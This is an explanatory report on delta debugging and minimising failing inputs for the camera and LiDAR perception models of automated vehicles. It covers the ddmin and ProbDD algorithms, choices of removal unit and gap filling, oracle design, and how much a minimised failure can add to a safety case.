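# Minimised failing inputs in perception testing and their value as safety evidence for automated driving

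## What is a minimised failing input, and what would count as evidence of safety?

An automated vehicle relies on a perception model, the learned component that identifies objects, lanes and free space in sensor data. When the model makes a mistake serious enough to break one of its requirements, engineers want to know which part of the data caused it. One method is to delete a piece of the data, run the model again, and keep the deletion if the mistake is still there. Repeating this many times leaves a minimised failing input, which is a small part of the original camera image, LiDAR scan or simulated scene on which the model still fails.

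The method comes from ordinary software testing, where programmers have used it to find bugs for more than twenty years. It is much less clear how much it can add to a judgement about road safety. A minimised failure shows that a vehicle's software can go wrong in a particular way, but a regulator usually also needs to know how often it goes wrong and how badly. Few published studies appear to reduce the raw sensor data of a driving perception model. Much of the evidence therefore comes from web browsers, image classifiers, robots and path planners, and some of it may not apply to cars.

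### What a perception model does, and how it fails

Automated vehicles typically carry cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. A test car that Uber ran in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had eleven cameras, eight radars and one LiDAR unit, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes how perception software combines the sensor data into a world model, typically a list of objects that each represent a road user or other movable thing nearby.

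Other software then acts on that list. In Baidu's Apollo driving system, one module predicts where each object will go, another plans the car's path, and another steers and brakes (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022, *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems*). An error in the list can therefore spread to every later step.

The simplest error is a missed object, which testers call a false negative. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers crashes of Teslas running Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that relies only on cameras. In crashes that happened in glare or similarly poor visibility, the system "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle". The opposite error is a phantom object, or false positive, where the system reports an object that does not exist.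 Engineers also call these "ghost" targets, as in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021).

A model can also detect an object but misclassify it. In the Tempe crash, which killed a pedestrian, the Uber system switched its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object for about five seconds, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The NTSB found that whenever the class changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path.

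Finally, the model can get an object's position or motion wrong. In March 2023 a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The rear half of the bus had hidden the front half, and the software inferred that the front was still moving forward while the bus was slowing down. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes the crash to prediction, not detection, though the two are not always easy to distinguish. A large position error can also count as a miss in one place and a phantom in another, according to *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*.

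### One failing case, from start to finish

In an invented example, a car drives down a residential street on a bright afternoon. Its camera image shows a delivery van at the kerb, a pedestrian stepping out from behind the van, two parked cars, a row of houses and the shadow of a tree. The perception model reports the van and the parked cars but not the pedestrian. If the model must report every pedestrian within 30 metres, this image is a failing case, which is an input on which the system breaks a stated requirement.

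An oracle is the rule by which a person or program decides whether a run passed, failed or cannot be judged. A browser crash is easy to recognise as a failure, but perception failures are harder to define, as *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) shows in detail. A tester compares the model's object list with a reference list and counts two objects as the same if they are close enough, for example if their centres are within 2 metres of each other. If the model detects only the rear end of a long truck, the centres may be too far apart, and the oracle then records both a phantom object and a missed one, even though the model detected the part of the truck that matters to the car.

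Hoss adds that a miss can be harmless if the object is far away, and that a correct match can be dangerous if the model's estimate of the object's speed is wrong. A minimised failing input depends on all of these choices. If the oracle was wrong to count the original image as a failure, the minimised image shows a failure that never mattered.

Input minimisation means removing parts of a failing input while the failure persists. In the street example, an engineer paints the houses grey and runs the model again. It still misses the pedestrian, so the houses stay out. The same happens with the parked cars and the shadow. But when the engineer paints over the van, the model detects the pedestrian, so the engineer puts the van back. The pedestrian has to stay as well, since a model cannot miss someone who is not in the picture. The remaining input contains only a pedestrian and a van, which suggests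 that the failure depends on how the two appear together.

Delta debugging automates this search by removing large chunks first, then smaller ones. It stops at an input that is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining element makes the failure disappear. A smaller failing input may still exist. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), who set out the method in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, point out that finding the smallest failing input for certain would require testing every subset. For an image cut into 100 patches, that is about a million trillion trillion runs.

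The removal unit is what one reduction step deletes. In ordinary software it might be a token, a line or a tree node, which are examples from *WDD* (2024), a paper on a refinement of delta debugging. In driving it could be a pixel, an image patch, a LiDAR point, a frame or a whole road user. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a technique that removes other vehicles from a simulated scenario one at a time and leaves each one out if the failure still occurs. The meaning of "1-minimal" depends on the unit. Even if no single object can be removed from an image without losing the failure, the image may still contain thousands of pixels that play no part in it.

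The input must also be valid, meaning that the vehicle's sensors could produce it in the vehicle's intended conditions of use. The reduced street fails this condition because it has grey rectangles where the houses stood, and no camera on a real road would record such a picture. Ordinary programs often check their inputs and reject invalid ones. The Fuzzing Book's *Reducing Failure-Inducing Inputs* gives the example of a short arithmetic expression fed to a program that first checks its syntax. All twenty attempts to shorten the expression broke the syntax, so the program rejected every one and the input stayed as long as before. Perception models generally have no such check. They return an object list for almost any grid of pixels, so a reduction can produce images that a car would never encounter.

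### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers use the word "minimal" for four different goals, and the results do not support the same conclusions.

Minimisation aims to find the smallest input that still causes the failure. Zeller and Hildebrandt demonstrated this on an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when someone tried to print it. After 57 automated tests, the page was reduced to a single HTML tag that still crashed the browser.

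The smallest change that breaks a passing input is a difference between an input that works and one that fails. Zeller and Hildebrandt explain it with an aircraft that crashes on one flight and not on another. Swapping the engines doesn't change the outcome, and neither do most other swaps, which leaves a piece of metal on the runway as the difference that matters. In the browser example, the difference was one character. Some studies of image models pursue a related goal, looking for the smallest change that makes a model misread a picture it had read correctly.

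The smallest set of tests is what remains when a company drops every test it can while still catching the same faults. To get the shortest recording, engineers cut stretches from the log of a drive that add nothing new, such as ten minutes in the same motorway lane. Deng and colleagues did both at once for Apollo, in a simulator, by removing segments that repeated a driving scene and trimming the long ones. The recordings shrank by over 34% and still revealed 99% of the deliberately planted faults that the full recordings had revealed.

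From here on, "minimised" refers only to the smallest failing input, in practice a 1-minimal one. In their work on test reduction, Deng and colleagues tried to preserve the ability to find many faults. Input minimisation instead preserves one failure and discards everything else, including all the evidence of what the model did right.

### Why engineers reduce failing inputs

In July 1999 the Mozilla project had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had simplified. Its managers asked volunteers to simplify them by hand. Zeller and Hildebrandt report that simplifying five reports earned a volunteer an invitation to the launch party, and simplifying twenty earned a T-shirt. The work was tedious but useful enough to reward, and it is still useful for the same reasons.

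Engineers minimise failing inputs mainly to diagnose failures faster. A scene with only a pedestrian and a van has fewer possible causes to check than a whole street. The time saved grows with the length of the test. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) work with simulations of lift traffic in which a single test can cover a full day and thousands of passengers, though only a few events may have caused the bad decision. They also found that reduced tests often reproduced a failure more reliably than the originals did. Their systems were lifts and a small mobile robot, so the finding may not hold for cars. It would be useful there, because driving simulators can also give different results on repeated runs of the same test.

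A reduced input also shortens the report that a colleague or supplier has to read and replay, and it helps engineers recognise duplicates. The Fuzzing Book notes that when several failures shrink to the same small input, they probably come from one fault, and one repair may fix them all. If a company has hundreds of images of missed pedestrians, reducing them can help it find out whether they come from many faults or only a few.

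All of this helps people repair a failure they already know about, but it was not designed to show that a vehicle is safe.

### Two claims that need different evidence

A minimised failure might support either of two claims about a vehicle. The weaker claim is that the system can fail in this particular way. A single example is enough to establish this, provided that the input is valid, the oracle is sound and the failure is real.

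The ambitious claim is "this system fails rarely enough". It covers all of the vehicle's driving, and whether it holds depends on how often each situation arises and how much harm follows. It also needs a boundary, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to operate. Under US federal policy, as the NTSB notes, these should include the speed range, roadways, geographic area and environmental conditions. Uber's testing in Tempe had a limit of 45 mph and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but it allowed any lighting. Missing a pedestrian at night was therefore a failure inside the domain, whereas missing one in a snowstorm would not have been.

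Companies can set out the ambitious claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. UL 4600, a voluntary industry standard for autonomous products, takes this approach. In the version that Hoss and colleagues reviewed, a manufacturer who claims that perception performs acceptably must support the claim with at least the false negative rate and the false positive rate. A minimised failure could show that a particular statement in the safety case is false, but it cannot provide either rate.

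Engineers have to test whether one minimised failure represents many inputs. Zeller and Hildebrandt argue that a minimal test case implies the most general context, because it leaves out every detail that the failure does not need. By that reasoning, a pedestrian beside a van might represent thousands of streets. But the reduction showed only that the model fails with the houses removed, not that it fails with different houses, different light or a different van.

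Two NHTSA investigations of Tesla show how the two claims differ in practice, although both investigations concern driver assistance, not driverless cars. In 2022 the agency began investigating complaints of "phantom braking" in an estimated 695,000 vehicles. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the agency closed the case in June 2026, having identified no collisions. Incidents had fallen from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency stated that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

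NHTSA does not say that a false detection caused the braking. But suppose one did, and an engineer had produced a minimised image in which a shadow alone made the model report a car. The image would have helped whoever had to fix the software, but it would have had little bearing on frequency and harm, the grounds on which the agency closed the case. Even the evidence on frequency was rough. The agency counted reports, not failures per mile, and it noticed that complaints rose around recalls and press coverage.

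By contrast, nine crashes, one of them fatal, were enough for NHTSA to move its investigation into poor visibility to a more intensive stage in March 2026, without any estimate of how often the system fails in glare. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to crashes being under-reported.

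## How does delta debugging reduce a failing input?

Delta debugging began as a way to find the code change that caused a failure. In *Yesterday, My Program Worked. Today, It Does Not. Why?*, Zeller (1999) describes a new release of the debugger GDB that no longer worked for him. Programmers had changed 178,000 lines since the previous release, and he wanted a program to find the change responsible. Zeller and Hildebrandt later applied the same idea to failing inputs. Their algorithm, ddmin, is still the basis of most tools that shrink test inputs.

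### The ddmin algorithm

ddmin treats a failing input as a set of elements, one for each removal unit. It also needs an oracle that can test any subset of them and report a fail, a pass or, if it can't tell, an unresolved result. In the street example, painting over half of the pedestrian might leave a shape that nobody could say the model ought to detect. That test would be unresolved.

Before the search starts, the full input must fail and the empty input must pass. The second condition usually holds for a missed pedestrian, because a blank image contains no pedestrian, but it may not hold for a phantom object. If the model reports a car even in a blank grey frame, ddmin has nothing to search for, because deleting the whole input does not remove the failure.

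The search then runs as follows, starting with n = 2:

1. Split the current input into n chunks of roughly equal size.
2. Test each chunk on its own. If one fails, discard the rest and return to step 1 with n = 2.
3. If no chunk fails, test each complement, which is the current input without one chunk. If a complement fails, delete the missing chunk for good and return to step 1 with n − 1 chunks, or 2 if that is larger.
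4. If no complement fails either, double n, up to one element per chunk, and return to step 1.
5. Stop when every chunk is a single element and no test in steps 2 and 3 has failed.

If a small chunk still fails when tested alone, most of the input can be discarded in one step, but a small chunk is less likely to contain everything required to trigger the failure. Testing a complement removes less of the input at a time but is more likely to reproduce the failure. The n − 1 in step 3 keeps the chunks the same size after a deletion, so the search doesn't have to restart from halves.

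Suppose an input has elements 1 to 8 and fails whenever it contains both 3 and 6. Halving doesn't work because 3 and 6 are in different halves. The table shows what ddmin does instead, omitting repeated tests.

| Current input | Chunks | New tests | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 2 | {1,2,3,4} and {5,6,7,8} pass | Split into 4 chunks |
| 1 to 8 | 4 | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} and {7,8} pass; {3,4,5,6,7,8} fails | Delete 1 and 2 |
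| 3 to 8 | 3 | {3,4,7,8} passes; {3,4,5,6} fails | Delete 7 and 8 |
| 3 to 6 | 2 | None | Split into 4 chunks |
| 3 to 6 | 4 | {3}, {4}, {5}, {6} and {4,5,6} pass; {3,5,6} fails | Delete 4 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 3 | {3,6} fails | Delete 5 |
| 3, 6 | 2 | None | Stop |

The result is {3,6}, after 16 different tests. In this case it is also the smallest failing input.

### 1-minimal is not the same as smallest

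An input c is 1-minimal if test(c) = fail and, for every element e in c, test(c without e) ≠ fail. ddmin always returns such an input, because it stops only after it has tried removing each remaining element individually. Because the definition requires only "not fail" rather than "pass", an element can stay in the result when the oracle returned no verdict on the input without it, even if the failure has nothing to do with it.

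Suppose the eight-element input fails if it contains element 8, and also if it contains 1, 2 and 3 together. ddmin first tests {1,2,3,4}, which fails, so it discards the other half, including element 8. The subsets {1,2} and {3,4} pass, as does each of the four remaining elements alone. Of the complements, {2,3,4}, {1,3,4} and {1,2,4} pass, but {1,2,3} fails. ddmin deletes element 4, then stops because removing any other element would make the input pass.

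{1,2,3} is 1-minimal, and none of its proper subsets fails, but it is three times the size of {8}. If ddmin had tested the second half first, it would have reached {8} in three tests instead of reaching {1,2,3} in 13. An engineer who saw only {1,2,3} would have no hint that element 8 alone breaks the system.

### How many tests it takes

ddmin is fastest when one element causes the failure and every subset containing that element fails. One half then always fails, and the search needs at most 2 log₂|c| tests, where |c| is the number of elements. For eight elements that is six tests.

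The worst case for an input of |c| elements has two phases. In the first, every test is unresolved, so ddmin keeps doubling the number of chunks until each holds one element. It runs 2n tests on n chunks, for a total of 2|c| + |c| + |c|/2 + … = 4|c|. In the second phase, only the last complement fails each time, so ddmin removes the elements one by one. Zeller and Hildebrandt count 2(|c| − 1) + 2(|c| − 2) + … + 2 = |c|² − |c| tests here. The two phases together take |c|² + 3|c| tests, or 88 for eight elements.

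Real inputs vary widely between these limits. Zeller and Hildebrandt fed random characters to Unix utilities and minimised the inputs that crashed them. For a plotting filter called CRTPLOT, ddmin cut a million characters to one in 24 tests. For FLEX, a tool that generates text scanners, it cut a million characters to 2,122 in 494 tests, then needed more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more. Most of the final tests confirm 1-minimality, which takes at least one test for each remaining element. Each FLEX test took only about a tenth of a second, but 10,000 one-minute simulated drives would take almost a week.

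### The Mozilla study

The best-known demonstration began with a bug report about the Mozilla browser, which crashed after a user opened a search page, printed it to a file with two margins set to .50, and then printed it again. Zeller and Hildebrandt recorded the session and found 95 user actions among 711 logged events. In 82 tests over 21 minutes, ddmin reduced the 95 actions to three: pressing Alt and P, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. The margins, the file option and the second printout were irrelevant to the crash.

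They then minimised the 896-line web page described earlier by removing whole lines, which left a single line after 57 tests. For 896 elements, the formulas above give about 20 tests at best and 805,504 at worst, so this run was close to the best case. The two reductions together took 139 tests and 35 minutes on a 500 MHz PC.

A further run, removing individual characters, cut the remaining line to a bare SELECT tag, the HTML code for a drop-down list, in 26 tests. In an earlier paper, *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, Hildebrandt and Zeller had done this step by hand.

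Delta debugging is well suited to the Mozilla page because most of the page had nothing to do with the crash. But a perception failure may depend on many parts of an image at once, in which case a 1-minimal input could be large and slow to find.

### What the method assumes

Four assumptions make delta debugging fast and its results easy to interpret. ddmin can run without the first three, but the results then mean less.

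Monotony means that adding elements never makes a failure go away, so if a set of elements passes, all its subsets pass too. Hildebrandt and Zeller explain that an older version of delta debugging relied on monotony and that ddmin does not, although ddmin can use it to skip tests. In the example with 3 and 6, eight of the 16 tests were on subsets of sets that had already passed, so a tester who assumed monotony could have skipped them. Monotony also strengthens 1-minimality, because it guarantees that no proper subset of the result fails.

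Without monotony, that guarantee does not hold. For example, a compiler might crash on a formula with an unnecessary pair of brackets around it. Removing only one bracket makes the code invalid and prevents the crash, so delta debugging keeps both, even though the compiler would still crash if both were removed.

Zeller and Hildebrandt describe a worse problem, which is that a reduction can end on a different failure from the one it started with. For example, a program might fail whenever an HTML tag is opened and never closed. If its input is an opening A tag, a closing A tag and an opening B tag, the unclosed B tag causes the failure. But if ddmin tests the opening A tag by itself, the program also fails, and the search ends on a tag that was closed in the original input.

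Perception models give little reason to expect monotony. A model might detect a pedestrian in a dark coat only because the wall behind them is pale. Painting over the wall would then make the model miss a pedestrian it detected in the original scene.

Unambiguity means that the failure has one cause in the input, so if two subsets both fail, the cause lies in the elements they share. The example with element 8 breaks this assumption, since {1,2,3,4} and {5,6,7,8} both fail but share no elements. The result then depends on the order of the tests, and ddmin returns only one of the causes. The Mozilla page had several SELECT tags, and ddmin kept one. Zeller and Hildebrandt advise fixing that fault first, then running the original test again to check for another cause. This is reasonable for a browser bug, where a programmer can correct the faulty line. It is harder to do with a perception model,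 which engineers often have to retrain, because retraining can change its behaviour on many other inputs.

Consistency means that every subset of the input gives a clear pass or fail. ddmin treats an unresolved test like a pass and puts the deleted elements back. This is cautious, but when many tests are unresolved, it slows the search and leaves elements in the result that may not matter.

Determinism means that the same input always gives the same result. If a failure occurs only some of the time, ddmin may keep an irrelevant chunk because the failure happened not to occur when that chunk was removed. It may also accept a deletion because the failure occurred by chance, then continue from an input that usually passes. In their first paper, Hildebrandt and Zeller list five crashes of a unit-conversion program. Four took between 623 and 662 tests to minimise, and the fifth took 221,095. In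 their 2002 paper, they left out the figures for two of the five, including the fifth, because they could not reproduce those crashes deterministically. This probably explains the fifth crash's much higher count, though they don't say so. The usual remedy is to run each test several times, which multiplies the number of runs.

### Probabilistic delta debugging

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the number of tests with a method they called probabilistic delta debugging (ProbDD). *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works and why it is faster.

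ProbDD gives each element a probability p of being necessary for the failure, initially the same for all. It sorts the elements from lowest to highest probability and tries deleting the first s together, choosing s to maximise the expected number of elements removed, s × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₛ). A larger s removes more elements if the deletion works, but is more likely to include a necessary one.

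If the failure still occurs after a deletion, ProbDD keeps the deletion. Otherwise, it restores the deleted elements and divides each of their probabilities p₁, …, pₛ by 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₛ), which increases them. If deleting a single element makes the failure disappear, that element's probability becomes 1 and ProbDD doesn't try to delete it again. The search ends when every remaining element has a probability of 1.

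With a starting probability of 0.25, for example, ProbDD tries to delete four elements at a time. After an unsuccessful attempt, their probabilities rise to 0.37 and it tries two at a time. Another unsuccessful attempt raises them to 0.61, after which ProbDD tests elements one by one.

Zhang and colleagues compared ProbDD with ddmin on 76 benchmarks: C programs that trigger compiler bugs, XML files that trigger bugs in a processing tool, and command-line utilities from which the algorithms had to remove unneeded code. ProbDD needed 27% less time and 52% fewer tests than ddmin, and their results did not differ significantly in size.

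The probabilities contribute little to ProbDD's performance. When all elements have the same probability p, the best chunk size makes the chance of a successful deletion about 1/e, whatever p is. Each unsuccessful round therefore multiplies p by about 1.58. Because the probabilities rise on a fixed schedule and contain almost no information about the input, a counter can replace them. Zhang and colleagues built a version that only counts rounds and found no significant difference from ProbDD in speed or result size. Removing the random ordering of elements also made no significant difference.

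ProbDD is faster than ddmin because it skips two kinds of test that almost never succeed. On the compiler benchmarks, 54% of ddmin's 901,128 tests kept one small chunk and deleted everything else, and only nine of these succeeded. Another 19% repeated an earlier attempt to delete a chunk, and 0.13% of those succeeded. The remaining tests succeeded about 5% of the time. The low success rate of keeping a single chunk may be why some descriptions of ddmin, such as the online textbook chapter *Delta Debugging*, try deleting each chunk first, although Zeller and Hildebrandt's algorithm starts by testing each chunk alone.

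The benchmarks included no images or driving scenes, so it is unclear whether the same tests would be wasted on driving data. A small fragment of a C program rarely compiles, but perception models don't reject fragments in this way.

ProbDD is faster but does not guarantee a 1-minimal result, because deleting one chunk can make an earlier one removable and ProbDD doesn't go back to check. On the compiler benchmarks, 76 of 6,871 ProbDD runs (1.1%) ended with a list that was not 1-minimal, from which 1.49 more elements could be removed on average. Repeating ProbDD until nothing changes largely solves this. However, a 1-minimal result is not necessarily small. In an eight-line example program from the same paper, ddmin removed one line after 30 tests and stopped at a 1-minimal input of seven lines. ProbDD removed six lines in eight tests, partly because of a lucky random choice.

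### Reducing structured inputs

Zeller and Hildebrandt minimised a C program of 755 characters that crashed the GCC compiler. The first two tests cut it to 188 characters. The next 731 tests only got it down to 77, because near the end almost every deletion broke the syntax, so the compiler rejected the program instead of crashing.

As *Delta Debugging* points out, a candidate that doesn't parse can't preserve a bug in a later stage of the compiler, such as optimisation.

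Later tools therefore parse the input into a tree first. In a program, the branches of the tree are functions, statements and expressions. Hierarchical delta debugging applies ddmin to one level of the tree at a time, so it can remove a whole function before it examines the statements inside the others. Perses uses the programming language's grammar to avoid most invalid candidates. More tests then produce a definite result, and the tools remove large irrelevant parts early.

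The result also depends on the smallest unit the tool removes. If it removes only whole statements, any statement the failure needs stays in full, including parts that play no role in the failure. To avoid this, the Mozilla study reduced the input by lines first and then by characters.

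## How can a failing camera image or LiDAR scan be reduced?

To run ddmin on a camera image or a LiDAR scan, an engineer has to decide how much to delete at each step, what to put in the gap, and how to check that the original failure is still there. These decisions were easy for the web page that crashed Mozilla, because its units were lines or characters, a deleted line left no gap, and a crash is easy to recognise. A street photo has no natural units, and deleting part of it leaves a hole that the model still processes.

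No published study appears to have used delta debugging to reduce real failures of a driving perception model. Valle and colleagues list the inputs that researchers have reduced with it, including XML documents, requests between microservices, logical formulas and tests of cyber-physical systems, but no camera images or LiDAR scans. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) uses delta debugging to shrink a model's input while preserving the model's prediction, though not for driving. In the closest work on driving data, researchers try to explain why a detector reported an object by looking for the part of the image or scan responsible.

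### Choosing what to delete

Small removal units give a more precise result but take longer. The table below applies ddmin's worst-case formula, |c|² + 3|c|, to a 224 × 224-pixel image with ten removable objects. It assumes 0.6 seconds per test, the time Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022) measured in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* for the fastest of five street-scene models.

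| Removal unit | Elements | Tests in the worst case | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 50,176 | About 2.5 billion | 48 years |
| Patch of 16 × 16 pixels | 196 | 39,004 | 6.5 hours |
| Object | 10 | 130 | 78 seconds |

Most reductions need far fewer tests than this, but starting with single pixels is still impractical. Starting with patches requires fewer tests, but a fixed grid cuts through objects, so one deletion might remove half a van and part of the pedestrian next to it.

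One solution is to start with large parts and divide only those that matter. Kelly, Chockler and colleagues (2023) did this in *You Only Explain Once* to explain detections by the object detector YOLO. They split the box around each detected object into parts, hid some of them and ran YOLO on the rest. When YOLO still detected the object from some combination of parts, they discarded the others and split the remaining parts again. By testing all the objects in an image at once, they explained ten detections in 271 runs, compared with 2,071 for an older tool. But the search never goes back to discarded parts, so its result depends on the order of the tests. In one case, it kept only a foot of a person whose whole body was in the picture.

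Whole objects are often the most useful unit for diagnosis, because an engineer can do more with the knowledge that the van matters than with a list of patches. However, the engineer needs the outline of every object and has to decide whether its shadow and reflection count as part of it. Outlines also take a long time to draw. Labelling every pixel by hand in Cityscapes, a public set of street photos, took more than 90 minutes per image on average, according to Woodlief and colleagues.

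Some failures, such as the changing classifications in the Tempe crash, depend on more than one image. An engineer might reduce the recording of such a failure by deleting frames, but each deletion makes moving objects jump. Filling the gap with a copy of the previous frame makes them stand still instead.

The largest unit that can be removed is a whole sensor. The Uber car had 20, so switching them off in turn would be quick and could show which sensor's data produced a phantom object. But a car's software may treat a sensor that sends no data as broken and change how it uses the others, which would leave the test unresolved.

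If an object appears in several sensors' data, the engineer has to remove it from all of them. Otherwise the camera image shows a van where the LiDAR scan shows an empty road. This is easiest in a simulator. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a tool that tests Apollo's perception software by editing simulated scenes. One of its six edits removes a randomly chosen obstacle. The simulator generates the sensor data from the edited scene, so the removed obstacle leaves no gap to fill.

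### Filling the gap in an image

When part of a real photo is deleted, something has to fill the gap. The simplest choice is a black or grey rectangle, which hides everything underneath but adds hard edges and a new shape. When Kelly and colleagues hid part of a person, YOLO sometimes reported an extra object of another class. Blurring avoids the hard edges, but a blurred van still has the colour and rough shape of a van, so the deletion is incomplete. Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) note in *DD-CAM* that the choice of blur, zeros or noise as the replacement can substantially change the quality and stability of an explanation.

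Inpainting software fills the gap left by a removed object with plausible background, such as empty road where a car stood. Woodlief and colleagues built a prototype that removed cars from street photos this way, but decided not to use it. Distortions and odd lighting showed where the cars had been. They also point out that larger gaps give less realistic results, and that nobody knows for certain what the filled area depicts, so the tester has no reliable label for it. Their inpainting software dated from 2018, and newer tools may do better.

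They had more success adding objects. Their method is a form of fuzzing, which tests a program on many automatically altered inputs. They started from Cityscapes photos, pasted in a car or pedestrian from another photo or changed a car's colour, and updated the pixel labels to match. To keep the images realistic, they pasted each object at the same position in the frame as in its original photo. They also required its lower left corner to be on the road, its brightness to be close to that of the area it covered, and the two photos to have similar vanishing points.

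Woodlief and colleagues generated 150,000 images, 50,000 for each type of edit, and ran all five segmentation models on them. These models assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The researchers recorded an inconsistency whenever an edit reduced a model's share of correctly labelled pixels by at least one percentage point. They found 1,210 inconsistencies in 750,000 runs. Added cars caused 877, added pedestrians 280 and colour changes 53. In the worst example they show, a pasted car covered part of a truck, and one model labelled some of the truck as a building. That model's share of correctly labelled pixels dropped by 23.3 percentage points.

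The study did not reduce any failures, but its edits would make good removal units because they are reversible. If a model fails after an engineer pastes ten objects into a photo, ddmin can remove any combination of them, and the original photo supplies the real background behind each one. A failure recorded on the road has no original photo without the objects. Another frame of the video may show what was behind a moving object, but a parked van may hide the same piece of pavement in every frame.

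Even these careful edits often looked wrong. The researchers inspected every image that reduced a score by five points or more, looking for faults such as missing shadows or a car at the wrong scale. For drops of five to ten points, they rejected between 47% and 75% of the images for four of the models and none for the fifth. They also tried to automate the check by training a classifier on more than 48,000 images. It learned to tell edited photos from untouched ones, but not realistic edits from unrealistic ones. A person needed a few seconds per image, so checking by hand is manageable for the 130 tests in the table's last row but not for 39,004.

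### Deleting points from a LiDAR scan

A LiDAR scan looks easier to reduce because it is a list of points, and a deleted point needs no replacement. Real scans also lose whole groups of points when one object hides another. In *OccAM's Laser*, Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022) used deletion to explain the output of 3D object detectors on scans from KITTI, a public driving dataset. They divided the space around the car into 20 cm cubes, deleted the points in a random selection of cubes, and ran the detector on the rest. After 3,000 runs, they scored each point by how well the detector had found the object when that point was present. This took about 50 seconds per scan for one fast detector.

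The examples include real errors. The detector mistook a dumpster for a vehicle, apparently because the dumpster's upper rear edge resembled a roof rail, and it made another false detection on a trailer with a licence plate. This is probably the closest published work to reducing a driving perception failure. However, the method gives every point an average score instead of returning a 1-minimal set, and nobody has checked whether the highest-scoring points alone would produce the false detection.

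Schinagl and colleagues also found that deleting points does not always remove an object. In some cases the detector still reported a car after they had deleted every point inside its box, because a distinctive gap remained in the ground points around it. A car stops the laser from reaching the road behind it, so the gap is a sign of a car. To remove the car properly, an engineer would have to add the ground points that the laser would have recorded if the car had not been there.

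A car 10 metres away fills about four times as many cubes as one 50 metres away, so deleting a single cube removes a much larger share of the distant car. Schinagl and colleagues compensated by deleting a smaller share of the cubes at greater distances. A ddmin search with cubes of one size would reduce distant objects more coarsely than nearby ones.

Other researchers have deleted points to cause failures. In *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019) studied PointNet, a network that classifies a single object from its points. PointNet calculates 1,024 values for each point, then keeps only the highest value in each of the 1,024 positions across all points. Points that supply none of these maxima have no effect on the result. In test objects with 2,048 points, only about 450 to 500 points supplied a maximum. If PointNet misclassified one of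 these objects, an engineer could in principle discard three quarters of the points at once, still get the same wrong answer, and then run ddmin on the rest. Wicker and Kwiatkowska did not try this, and the shortcut depends on PointNet's design.

They looked instead for the fewest deletions that would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Changing 26 points was enough for PointNet to classify a car as a sofa. They also tested objects cut out of KITTI scans, which PointNet classified with 73% accuracy. Deleting a random quarter of the points reduced accuracy to 72.5%, while deleting a deliberately chosen quarter reduced it to 49.5%. For VoxNet, which divides space into cubes, the same amount of deliberate deletion reduced accuracy from 71.5% to zero. *PointCloud Saliency Maps* (2018) reports a similar contrast on computer-modelled objects. PointNet's accuracy was 44.3% after 200 of 1,024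 points were deliberately deleted, compared with 87.7% after random deletion.

These attacks start from correct results rather than failing inputs, but they suggest that deleting a few points during reduction could also cause a new failure. The oracle would then have to distinguish it from the original one.

Point cloud "simplification" is a separate subject from reducing a failing LiDAR scan. *Fast Attention-Based Simplification of LiDAR Point Clouds for Object Detection and Classification* (Rozsa, Madaras and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that discards points to save computing time while keeping detection accurate.

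### Phantom objects and missed objects need different oracles

Testers often compare two boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A detection typically counts as correct if its IoU with the reference box is above a threshold such as 0.5, as Wang and Su (2019) explain in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*.

For a phantom object, the oracle can check whether the model still reports an object of the same class in nearly the same place as the original phantom. The test fails if it does and passes otherwise. The search can delete any part of the input, so it ends with the least evidence that still produces the phantom. For the trailer, this might be little more than the licence plate.

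Existing tools do something similar for correct detections. Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly (2024) tested one such tool on four sets of driving videos in *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*. The tool ranks the pixels of the first frame by their influence on a detection, then hides the lowest-ranked ones, using a binary search to find how many it can hide before the detection disappears. For later frames, it moves and rescales the ranking to follow the object, which is about a hundred times faster than calculating a new ranking each time.

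The same procedure could be used on a phantom, since it only requires a detection to preserve. The binary search assumes monotony: once enough pixels are visible for a detection, revealing more will not undo it. Perception models may not behave this way. The tool checks that the remaining pixels produce the detection, so if the assumption is wrong, it may keep more pixels than necessary, but they will still be sufficient for the detection.

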